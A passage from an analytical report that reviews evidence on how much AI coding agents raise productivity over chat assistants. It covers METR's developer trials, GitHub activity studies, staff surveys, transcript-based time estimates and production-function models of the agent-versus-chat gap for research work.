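METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results and gives reasons not to rely on them. The trial covered 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

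| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

As before, a negative number means that AI saved time. Neither result from the second trial is significantly different from zero, but there is stronger evidence that the effect changed between the trials. On METR's logarithmic scale, the estimate for returning developers is a little over two standard errors below the first trial's estimate, which would be unusual if AI had the same effect in both. Better tools are a likely reason for the change, but only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and they may differ from the other six.

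If familiarity and project size explain the first result, AI should have helped the new developers more, because METR drew them from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. But the effect among them was smaller, so either the explanation is incomplete or the trial missed the work on which they gained most.

METR's trial had selection effects, and the missing developers and tasks probably had more to gain from AI than those that remained. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

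A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if it omits a few tasks. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI cuts that time by 4%. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. If the developer submits only the nine small tasks, the trial will correctly measure a 4% saving on them but miss almost all of the benefit. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total time by nearly half, from 38 hours to about 19.

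The example is the best case for a large hidden gain. If the developer would never have done the last task by hand, it is one of METR's Cadillac tasks, and the time saved overstates the gain in value. The productivity gap also depends on whether the developer needed an agent. A chat assistant might have cut the 20 hours to four by writing most of the code, in which case the agent saved only two more hours.

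Most of the remaining problems also make AI look less useful than it was. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the tasks they completed without AI were easier than those they completed with it, so the comparison understates the time AI saved. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to report their time. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saved these developers, but notes that the selection seems to affect only a minority of people and tasks.

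An outside reanalysis of the data METR released estimates that AI saved developers 6% of their time across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. If half of the relevant work is missing from the data and resembles the high end of what METR observed, the overall saving would be roughly 20%.

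That figure is a guess, because nobody has the missing data. The reanalysis reached its one-hour threshold after some experimentation to find a large difference, and it gives no measure of uncertainty for its estimates. It also assumes that the missing work resembles the best cases in the sample. That assumption would fail if people withheld the kinds of tasks that the sample no longer includes, such as the 20-hour one. In other respects, the 20% is a deliberately high scenario. The reanalysis bases the missing developers' saving on the one developer who gained most, and it assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, while METR thinks that selection affects only a minority of each.

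METR is considering new designs, such as shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, or trials that give everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. That would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part. A trial comparing agents with chat assistants would probably lose fewer people, because nobody would have to work without AI, though the most enthusiastic agent users might still decline.

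### A trial with a chat assistant

Few trials compare working with a modern chat assistant to working without AI. The Anthropic experiment with 52 engineers is useful because its assistant was close to what a restriction to non-agentic AI would allow. It ran in a sidebar, could see the participant's code, and could write the correct solution on request, but participants put the code into their program themselves.

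Participants with the assistant took about 23 minutes on average and those without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The uplift was about 1.09, even though the assistant could have solved the whole task. It was small partly because writing questions took time. Several participants spent up to 11 minutes on this, nearly a third of the time they had.

Completion time depended more on how people used the assistant than on whether they had it. The four who left all the code to it finished in 19.5 minutes. The four who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors took 31 minutes, longer than the average person without AI. An agent would take over much of that second group's work. But participants chose their own approach, and those who got stuck may have had more errors to ask about. The comparison suggests where an agent might save time, but with four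 people in each group, it can't show how much.

The task also limited the gain. Participants were learning a new library and knew a quiz would follow, so some had a reason to read and think instead of copying an answer. The assistant lowered quiz scores most on questions about finding errors, the skill researchers need most when they check an AI's code. A researcher who already knows the tools and only wants a working script might save more time with the same assistant and give up less learning.

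### How large the gap could be

One could divide the uplift from a trial with agents by the uplift from a trial with chat. When a trial reports a change in time, the uplift is 1 divided by the fraction of time that remains, so a change of −18% gives 1/0.82, or about 1.22.

| Trial | Tools | Uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Autocomplete | 2.26 | 1.27 to 9.1 |
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete | 1.26 | 1.06 to 1.46 |
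| Anthropic | Chat assistant | 1.09 | Includes 1 |
| Becker and colleagues, first trial | Autocomplete, chat and interactive agents | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| METR, returning developers | Any AI, including agents | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| METR, new developers | Any AI, including agents | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Dividing METR's results by Anthropic's gives a ratio of 0.77, 1.12 or 0.96, depending on which group of METR's developers is used. Using the web server trial instead of Anthropic's would make agents look worse than autocomplete by a factor of nearly two or more. None of these ratios means much, because the trials differ in people, tasks and models as well as in tools. Working without AI would be a common baseline only if the same people did the same work in both trials.

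A single trial can still put limits on the gap. Let *U*<sub>A</sub> be uplift when people may use agents along with everything weaker, and *U*<sub>C</sub> uplift when they may use only chat assistants. The productivity gap is *U*<sub>A</sub>/*U*<sub>C</sub>. People who judge their tools correctly will use chat only where it helps, so *U*<sub>C</sub> is at least 1. They will also use an agent only where it beats chat, so *U*<sub>A</sub> is at least as large as *U*<sub>C</sub>. Together, these give

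1 ≤ gap ≤ *U*<sub>A</sub>

The gap equals *U*<sub>A</sub> if chat assistants are useless and 1 if they provide the whole benefit. For METR's returning developers, it would lie between 1 and 1.22. If a chat assistant alone had given them an uplift of 1.1, the gap would be 1.11. The trial can't show where in that range the gap falls, because no developers worked with chat but without agents.

If a restriction removes only the agents, the share of output lost is 1 − 1/gap. Because the gap is at most *U*<sub>A</sub>, this loss is at most 1 − 1/*U*<sub>A</sub>, which is the share of time AI saves. If AI cuts the time for a task by 18%, losing only the agents can reduce output on such tasks by at most 18%. At the favorable end of the interval for returning developers, the limit is 38%. For a researcher who would spend 40% of the week on such tasks without AI, and gains nothing from AI on other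 work, the corresponding limits on the loss of total output are about 7% and 15%.

The first METR trial shows how the assumption of good judgment can fail. The developers kept using AI without noticing that it slowed them down, and chat users could do the same. If chat assistants lowered output to 0.9 of what people produce alone, an uplift of 1.22 with agents would imply a gap of about 1.36 between agents and chat. Under a restriction on agents, researchers who noticed the problem could work without AI, which would bring the loss back to 18%.

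Selection effects are a more serious problem for the upper limit, because they probably make the trial underestimate *U*<sub>A</sub>. With the 20-hour task included, the imaginary developer with ten tasks has an uplift of about 2, and the largest possible loss from a restriction rises from 4% to 49%. The data are also from late 2025, and agents have improved since. METR's figures therefore limit the gap only for the tasks developers were willing to submit and the agents they had at the time. The gap could be much larger on work that people now refuse to do without AI, if a chat assistant can't do most of that work too.

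## Developer activity records before and after agents were adopted

Activity records don't depend on developers agreeing to work without AI, a requirement that weakened METR's second trial. They cover whatever developers chose to do, including the kind of large task that people held back from the trial. But developers also choose when to adopt a tool, so researchers have to estimate what those developers would have done without it. Demirer and colleagues did this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, covering autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents.

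### Pairing each adopter with an earlier developer

Demirer and colleagues first had to determine when each developer started using each tool. For autocomplete, they used the start of a GitHub Copilot subscription in 2022, when Copilot offered no other AI feature. They took the date of each developer's first use of Copilot's interactive agent from Microsoft's internal records. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md when a session starts, so they treated a developer's first change to such a file as the start of Claude Code use. Autonomous agents leave clearer traces, such as pull requests from Copilot's bot account.

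The comparison then worked as follows for a developer who adopted an agent on, say, 10 September 2025:

1. Count the developer's commits in each of the 11 weeks before that date.
2. Among developers who never adopted any of the tools, find those who opened a pull request on 10 September 2024. Choose the one with the closest number of commits over the preceding 11 weeks.
3. Divide each person's weekly commits by that person's own average over the 11 weeks.
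4. Subtract the match's figure from the adopter's for each week, and average the differences over all pairs.

If the adopter goes from four commits a week to ten, the new level is 2.5 times the old one. If the match goes from four to five, the new level is 1.25 times the old one. The difference between the two ratios is 1.25, so this pair counts as a gain of 125%.

The match has to be active on the same date because people often adopt a new tool at the start of a busy period. The one-year shift matters because many developers in 2025 used AI without leaving a public trace, so an apparent non-user from that year might also have used an agent. Comparing the same time of year also balances holidays and university terms.

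Adopters and their matches followed similar trends in the weeks before adoption, as they should if the matching worked. Demirer and colleagues then repeated the analysis for two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines). Commits jumped when people adopted either tool, but most of the increase soon faded. After 21 to 30 weeks, commits were still up 14% for GitHub Pro, which could easily be chance, and 23% for Docker. Docker may itself make people more productive, so Demirer and colleagues treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias from busy periods. They also use weeks 21 to 30 for their main results on AI, because people experiment heavily at first. Commits by users of interactive agents rose by 259% in the week of adoption.

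The placebo tests make it unlikely that the effect is entirely spurious, but they can't rule out a larger bias for agents than for Docker. Someone who has just decided to build an ambitious project has an obvious reason to try an agent that week, and may still be working on the project six months later.

### From commits to releases

Autocomplete raised commits by about 36%. Interactive agents raised them by 109%, and commits made by autonomous agents added another 34% of the developer's earlier output. Demirer and colleagues add these effects to get rounded cumulative gains of 40% with autocomplete, 140% with autocomplete and interactive agents, and 180% with all three. These totals combine separate estimates for people who adopted different tools in different years, and no single group of developers in the study went through all three stages.

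The gains are much smaller at later stages of the work. The ratio in the table is output with all the tools divided by output with autocomplete alone.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Ratio | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 5.3 | +183% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 2.6 | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.0 | +23% |
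| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.2 | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.3 | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.2 | +12% |

A cumulative gain of 180% in commits means 2.8 times the original output, and a gain of 40% means 1.4 times, so the ratio is 2.8/1.4 = 2.0. For releases, the versions of a program that developers publish for others to use, the ratio is 1.3/1.1, or about 1.2. If these ratios were the productivity gap, giving up agents would halve commits but reduce releases by only about 15%.

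However, the comparison tool is autocomplete, not a chat assistant. Demirer and colleagues left chatbots out because people use them on many platforms and for much besides programming. Researchers who gave up agents would still have both autocomplete and chat. If chat adds anything to autocomplete, the gap would be smaller than these ratios suggest.

The commit ratio may also be too low. Developers who adopted agents in 2025 could already use autocomplete and chat, so their earlier output probably included some of the gains from both. In that case, the agents' effects apply directly to a baseline with non-agentic tools, and the ratio for commits is 1 + 1.09 + 0.34, or about 2.4. The same calculation for releases still gives 1.2. The study didn't record how many of these developers used chat.

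The release figure may also be too high. Docker users increased their releases by 12%, so up to 12 percentage points of the 20% gain from interactive agents could be bias. Subtracting them would leave a gain of 8%. On several measures, including releases, the estimated effect of autocomplete is no larger than Docker's, so the autocomplete figures are weak evidence that autocomplete changed anything. Demirer and colleagues consider their autocomplete result consistent with the company trials by Cui and colleagues, which found 26% more pull requests. The Demirer estimate for pull requests is 11%, which is much lower but within the trials' margin of error.

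The way Demirer and colleagues count releases could hide some gains. For each week, they count how many of a developer's recent projects published at least one release. A project that publishes a release every month would look no more productive even if each release contained twice as many improvements. The analysis also includes only developers who had at least one release in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most developers.

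App store data are another check on finished output. Through early 2025, 30,000–50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps appeared each month, and in April 2026 about 100,000 did. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users had no more attention to give. Both explanations could also apply to research, where additional papers may be poor and colleagues have limited time to read them.

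### Which developers gained most

The averages give every developer equal weight, and people who did little before adoption had large percentage gains. Suppose one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%, from 101 to 112. The typical adopter in this study made only two or three public commits a week before adopting an agent.

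Demirer and colleagues divided developers into four groups by earlier activity and found that interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active group and 62% in the most active. In the most active group, autocomplete raised commits by 21% and autonomous agents added 7%. Commits in that group would therefore be 1.90 times the baseline with all three tools and 1.21 times with autocomplete alone, a ratio of about 1.6. In the most active tenth of developers, interactive agents raised commits by only 12% and did not measurably change releases. Researchers who program every day probably resemble these active developers more than they resemble the average person in the sample, so a ratio of 2.0 on commits is likely too high for them.

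Commits rose by 199% among developers who adopted Claude Code but by only 43% among those who adopted Copilot's interactive agent. Claude Code may be the better tool, or its users may have been more skilled, since it runs mainly from a command line. The study can't separate these explanations.

The effect of Claude Code grew over time. Among people who adopted it in its first three weeks, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The model behind autocomplete did not change during the study, and early users of autocomplete showed no such increase. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models probably explain more of the growth than practice does. Their activity data end in early 2026, so the current gap in commits could be larger.

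### Why faster coding produces fewer extra releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline from code to releases with a model of production in which the six kinds of output in the table above are layers. Each layer combines the output of the previous one with new effort, such as deciding what belongs together, checking it, or preparing it for users. AI can supply some of this effort, but a person has to review what it produces. If an agent writes 1,000 lines and the reviewer has an hour, which is enough to review 200, only 200 lines are usable.

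How much extra code helps then depends on how easily it can replace human effort at the next layer. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%, assuming producers choose the cheapest mix. At an elasticity of 0.25, if code became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, producers would use only about 2.5% more code per hour of effort. At zero, the two inputs would have to stay in a fixed proportion, while at a very high elasticity, code could almost entirely replace the effort.

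For a layer *s*, let *y*<sub>s</sub> be its output, *y*<sub>s−1</sub> the output of the previous layer, *e*<sub>s</sub> the effort added at this layer, and α the weight on the previous layer's output. The production formula is

*y*<sub>s</sub> = [α *y*<sub>s−1</sub><sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α) *e*<sub>s</sub><sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If AI multiplies the previous layer's output by *A* and effort at this layer stays the same, this layer's output grows by a factor of

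*G* = [θ *A*<sup>ρ</sup> + 1 − θ]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here θ is the percentage by which the layer's output rises when the previous layer's output rises by 1%. Demirer and colleagues fitted θ and σ to the autocomplete results because autocomplete directly helps only with writing lines of code. They got θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ = −3.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. With these values, the formula gives 1.54 times as many files (the measured figure was 1.51), then 1.30 times as many commits (1.36), 1.19 times as many pull requests (1.11), 1.13 times as many projects (1.14) and 1.09 times as many releases (1.10). Most of the gain disappears between lines of code and files, as the model predicts when extra code is a poor substitute for the effort of organising it.

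The formula also limits how much additional code alone can increase releases. As *A* approaches infinity, the gain at the next layer approaches (1 − θ)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>, or about 1.59. After all five steps, unlimited code would increase releases by only about 9%, almost exactly what the formula gives for autocomplete. Interactive agents increased releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must also help at later stages. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from files, commits and pull requests, where interactive agents had much larger effects than the extra lines of code alone would predict. Autonomous agents had an unusually large effect on pull requests, probably because they create them directly.

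Chat assistants can also write large amounts of code. If agents only made code easier to write, researchers restricted to chat would keep most of the benefit to finished work. The advantage of agents over chat has to come from later steps, such as combining changes, running tests and preparing the result for review.

The elasticity is a rough estimate. Demirer and colleagues fitted two parameters to five numbers, assumed both parameters are the same at every layer, and describe the exercise as suggestive. The model also holds human effort at later layers fixed, although people who spend less time writing code can spend more on review, which would let more of the gain reach finished output.

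Among people who adopted Docker, the increase also shrank at later stages, from 183% in lines of code to 23% in commits and 12% in releases. Docker doesn't write code, so this decline probably wasn't caused by human bottlenecks after faster coding. People may add many files when they start a project and publish versions of it much later. If autocomplete users did the same, part of the model's evidence that code and effort are poor substitutes is just this ordinary pattern. Interactive agents had much larger effects than Docker at most stages, so the decline from code to releases among their users is harder to dismiss, even if the value of 0.25 is uncertain.

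### Projects that already used AI

A developer's own commits don't show whether the whole project is moving faster. If one person submits twice as many changes and colleagues spend their time reviewing them, the project may gain little. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, therefore measured monthly activity for whole repositories, the shared folders that hold a project's code. They defined adoption as the first pull request they could attribute to an agent.

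Agarwal and colleagues separated projects by earlier AI use. In 401 projects, there was no visible trace of an AI code editor at any time. Another 117 contained configuration files for Cursor, Windsurf or GitHub Copilot before the first agent pull request. They matched each project to up to three others with the same main language and a similar chance of adopting an agent, as estimated from earlier activity. Projects that adopted agents later also served as comparisons until they did.

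| Change after agent adoption | No visible earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings from automated code checks | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

In projects without a visible AI editor, commits more than doubled in the month of adoption, and activity remained higher six months later. Projects that had already used an AI editor had a brief increase, but by the sixth month commits were about 35% lower than expected and lines added about 61% lower. The estimates for this second group are imprecise, with a 95% interval for the average change in commits of about −14% to +23%.

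The 3% increase is better evidence of what autonomous agents add to interactive ones than of what agents add to non-agentic AI. By 2025, Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot all included interactive agents, so many of these projects probably moved from one kind of agent to another. A restriction to non-agentic AI would rule out both kinds. The result fits the finding by Demirer and colleagues that autonomous agents added less to commits than interactive agents did. The projects in this group were also larger and more popular, so reviewing and combining changes may have taken more time.

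Some projects in the other group must also have used chat assistants before adopting agents, because a developer can paste code from a chatbot without leaving a configuration file. The group's 36% gain is therefore partly a gain over chat rather than over unaided work, but the data don't show how large that part is.

The extra complexity is a drawback that commit counts don't measure. Agarwal and colleagues measured it with a program that scores how difficult code is to follow, adjusting for the size of the codebase. Complexity stayed higher for months in both groups, even where activity had stopped growing. But agents can't have caused all of the increase, because complexity in projects with an earlier AI editor was already above the comparison level two months before adoption. In research, complexity matters little in a script that produces one plot, but it could slow a team down in a shared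 evaluation tool used for years, because every later change takes longer to check.

### How people use the two kinds of tool

In early 2025, soon after coding agents became widely available, people used them differently from chat assistants. Anthropic (2025) analysed 500,000 coding interactions from one week in April on Claude Code and the Claude.ai chat site. An automated classifier judged that the AI carried out the task, rather than working on it together with the user, in 79% of Claude Code conversations and 49% of Claude.ai conversations.

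That category includes conversations in which the user keeps returning errors for the AI to fix, which made up 36% of coding conversations on Claude Code and 21% on Claude.ai. In another 44% on Claude Code and 28% on Claude.ai, users handed over a task with minimal interaction. So in about half of coding conversations with the chat assistant, people were already asking the AI to do the work, and an agent would mainly save them the effort of copying and running code. In the rest, people were more often learning, checking their work or developing an idea in steps, and might keep using chat even if they had an agent.

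Anthropic did not measure whether either tool made anyone more productive. Users also chose their own tool and tasks, so the difference doesn't show what the same person would do if restricted to chat.

Early users of Claude Code were not typical developers. Work for startups made up about 33% of its conversations, nearly 20 percentage points more than on Claude.ai. Anthropic inferred this from the conversations and considers it preliminary. Alignment researchers often work in small groups on new code, so they may be more like these early adopters than like developers at large companies. If so, the large gains among Claude Code users are more relevant to them, though those users may still have been unusually skilled or busy.

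### What these counts mean for research

Commits, like the merged code in Anthropic's eightfold figure, are a poor measure of research progress. A researcher can run 50 experiments by changing one setting on the command line, without making a commit. An agent may make 50 commits to answer the same question, one for each setting it tries. A single commit that fixes a bug in an evaluation can matter more than either set of experiments, because it may overturn a paper's main result.

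The later stages are more informative, though the match with software is loose. Writing code corresponds to preparing an experiment. Reviewing a pull request resembles deciding whether a result is real, which includes looking for bugs, adding controls and ruling out other explanations. A release corresponds to a paper, dataset or method that other researchers can use, and the closest equivalent to app usage is whether anyone builds on it.

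Review is probably the harder step in alignment research, where there is seldom a known correct answer to check against. Research also has an important stage before any code exists, when someone chooses the question. Demirer and colleagues note that their model could include such creative stages, with AI proposing ideas and people selecting among them, but they did not measure any. Nobody has estimated the elasticity for alignment work, so 0.25 is at best a starting assumption there.

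For these reasons, the release ratio of 1.2 is a better guide to the gap in finished research than the commit ratio of 2.0, but it could still be too low. In software, the team often knows what it wants to build, but in research a quick experiment can show that an idea is wrong and save months of work on it. That would lead to better papers, but not necessarily more of them. The study also followed developers for only about seven months after adoption, and the effect on releases built up gradually. Many research projects take longer than that from the first experiment to publication.

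## What researchers report about their own gains

Commits and releases leave out much of a research project, such as reading, planning and deciding what a result means. Researchers see all of this work, so METR, Anthropic and others have asked them how much AI adds to it. To answer, they have to compare what they did with what they imagine they would have done without AI, and they can get this badly wrong.

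### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 200 researchers, academics and PhD students. Most of the rest were software engineers, founders and managers. METR found them mainly through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its own staff and their contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded. Those who did may have thought more about AI than their colleagues, or held stronger views on it, so the results may not hold for researchers in general.

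One question asked about speed and three asked about value:

- how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

The median answers on value ranged from 1.4 to 2, and the median on speed was 3. METR meant the questions about months and fractions to be roughly equivalent. Someone who would have needed two months to do last month's work without AI should also say that one month without AI would have produced about half the value. But the answers to these questions differed noticeably, so the wording probably explains part of the spread between 1.4 and 2.

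METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 by March 2027. On average, respondents had used AI for programming for 19 months but coding agents for only seven, so many probably weren't using agents in March 2025. Dividing 2 by 1.3 gives about 1.5, a rough measure of how much they think they gained by moving from the mostly non-agentic tools of early 2025 to those available a year later.

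Better models account for some of that 1.5. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. A chat assistant would also be more useful with a 2026 model than with one from 2025. If respondents remember 2025 correctly and few of them used agents then, the productivity gap between agents and chat assistants running the same model should be smaller than 1.5.

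People who used Claude Code or Codex reported larger gains in value than others did. Agents may have made them more productive, but people who get more out of AI are also more likely to take up agents. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff answered more accurately because they know how badly developers in its 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect. The staff could instead have overcorrected, or AI could help less with the work they do.

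The largest reported gains look doubtful. METR examined seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that METR found hard to believe. One did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this showed an increase in output rather than in its value. METR had too little information to judge the last two.

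METR also asked what respondents would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary, but METR had Claude estimate salaries from each person's employer and location, and some people named more than their whole salary. Employers receive much of the benefit, so workers' answers may understate the tools' value. To judge a restriction to non-agentic AI, it would be more useful to know what people would pay to keep agents if they could keep chat assistants for free.

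### Time saved on tasks done with an agent

METR has also tried to estimate gains from records of what agents did, without relying on people's own estimates. It analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. The estimate works as follows:

1. One language model, GPT-4o, summarises the agent's actions in each long transcript but keeps the code changes.
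2. A second, GPT-5, decides which of the user's requests succeeded and estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same results without AI. Failed and abandoned work counts as zero, and so does time spent setting up agents.
3. The day's total is divided by the person's active time with Claude Code.

If an engineer would have needed 12 hours for work that took the staff member three, the time savings factor is 4. The estimates ran from about 1.5 to 13, including statistical uncertainty. They apply only to tasks done with Claude Code, and for most of the seven, those tasks filled less than half of a working day. The last column below shows what the estimates would imply for a full eight-hour day if AI saved no time on anything else.

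| Staff member | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Time savings factor | Implied speed uplift over the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.3 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| B | 4.1 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| C | 3.9 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| D | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| E | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| G | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The median falls from 3.9 on tasks done with the agent to 1.9 over the whole day, before adjusting for low-value work. Even the lower figure covers only days when people used Claude Code, and two of the seven used it on just 11 days that month.

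The METR analysis treats each factor as a soft upper bound on the person's real uplift, partly because GPT-5 tends to overestimate the time people would have needed. Its estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of 34 estimates made by staff, but most were too high. GPT-5 often counts a task as successful if the user leaves, and it doesn't detect when a new session repeats work that failed in an earlier one. Its estimates are also for a general engineer, although people mostly do tasks they specialise in and would finish sooner. When several staff estimated their own savings at the end of the day, every answer was below the figure from the transcripts.

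The other main reason is that people use agents for Cadillac tasks. In one staff member's sample of eight pull requests, these tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If they were worth nothing, a factor of 3.9 would fall to about 2.1. They are presumably worth something, so the factor for value is between the two.

The bound is soft because AI could save even more time on work outside Claude Code, though METR thinks this is unlikely for these seven people. The bound is on uplift over working without AI, so the bound on the productivity gap should be lower.

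### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

The largest reported gain in output at an AI company is Anthropic's. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

Lines of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, even though staff were copying snippets from chatbots in the later years. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and rose faster in 2026, when it could work alone for longer. This suggests that chat assistants added little to code output and agents added a lot. But the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were much weaker than today's, so the output of engineers restricted to a 2026 chat assistant would probably not fall all the way back to the 2024 level.

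Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March 2026 it polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Outside researchers have been more sceptical of such polls. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says it is unclear what the figure means. One straightforward reading is that AI is worth as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

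### From lines of code to research output

Kwa, a METR researcher, asked in July 2026 how much more research an individual must be producing if code output has risen eightfold. The answer depends on how much of the job is coding and on how well extra code can make up for a lack of everything else. The simplest version uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

*Y* = *q*<sub>n</sub><sup>β</sup> *q*<sub>o</sub><sup>1−β</sup>

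Here *Y* is research output, *q*<sub>n</sub> the amount of code, *q*<sub>o</sub> the amount of other work, and β the share of time spent coding before AI. If code output grows by a factor *M* and other work stays the same, uplift is

*U* = *M*<sup>β</sup>

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Kwa makes five assumptions to get there:

- A line of code is as useful as it was before AI.
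- Researchers used to spend half their time coding.
- AI doesn't help with anything except code.
- AI speeds up all code equally.
- Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

Cobb-Douglas also fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1, so Kwa tried other values. Let *g* be how many times faster AI makes coding per hour. When researchers can shift their time between coding and other work,

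*U* = [β*g*<sup>σ−1</sup> + 1 − β]<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup> and *M* = *g*<sup>σ</sup> / *U*<sup>σ−1</sup>

Since *M* is known, the two equations give *g* and *U* for any elasticity σ. At σ = 0.5, coding must have become 23 times faster, researchers now spend only 17% of their time on it, and uplift is 2.75. At σ = 3, coding became only 4.2 times faster, researchers spend 95% of their time on it, and uplift is 3.07. Uplift hardly changes because researchers produce eight times as much code in both cases, and a larger speed-up for the same increase in code implies that extra code is worth less. The two values are unusually close partly by luck, since σ has almost no effect on uplift when *M* is about 7.4.

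The elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues fitted to software is a poor match for Anthropic. With that value, Kwa's equations would give an uplift of about 2.5 only if AI had made coding some 270 times faster and Anthropic's researchers spent 1.5% of their time coding. Either code can replace other effort more easily at Anthropic than it did in that study, or the company is producing far more code than would be worthwhile under Kwa's assumptions. If it is producing too much, the estimate of 2.83 is too high.

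The other assumptions matter more than the elasticity. The rows below with a 30% coding share or 2.5 times as much useful code, and the first row on longer code, apply Kwa's simple formula to other inputs.

| Assumption changed | Uplift |
|---|---|
| None | 2.83 |
| AI also makes other work 1.3 times as productive | 3.22 |
| AI speeds up important code less than routine code | 2.33 to 2.66 |
| AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function | 2.09 |
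| AI writes 1.83 times as many lines and speeds up important code less | 1.84 to 2.08 |
| Coding took 30% of the time before AI | 1.87 |
| Only 2.5 times as much useful code | 1.58 |
| Only 2.5 times as much useful code, and coding took 30% of the time | 1.32 |

The 1.83 figure comes from METR's 2025 trial, in which ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase at Anthropic. Output per person had reached 2.5 times the old level by late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level with models that, anecdotally, were not much wordier.

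The figure of 2.5 comes from Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's who finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into a single measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy as human code and that much of the remaining increase could have very little value. For example, METR staff have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. People may also spend more time coding because it has become more fun, which would violate the assumption that they divide their time well.

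Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5. An uplift above 2 seems plausible for people who used to spend half their time coding, but the evidence for it is fragile. Even if the rest of the simple model holds, the uplift is below 2 for anyone who spent less than a third of their time coding.

The baseline for Kwa's figure of 2.5 includes years in which Anthropic's staff already had chatbots. The figure is useful for estimating the productivity gap because it partly compares 2026 agents with older chat assistants, as well as with unaided work. Better chat assistants would narrow the difference, so 2.5 is closer to an upper estimate of the gap for these researchers than a central one.

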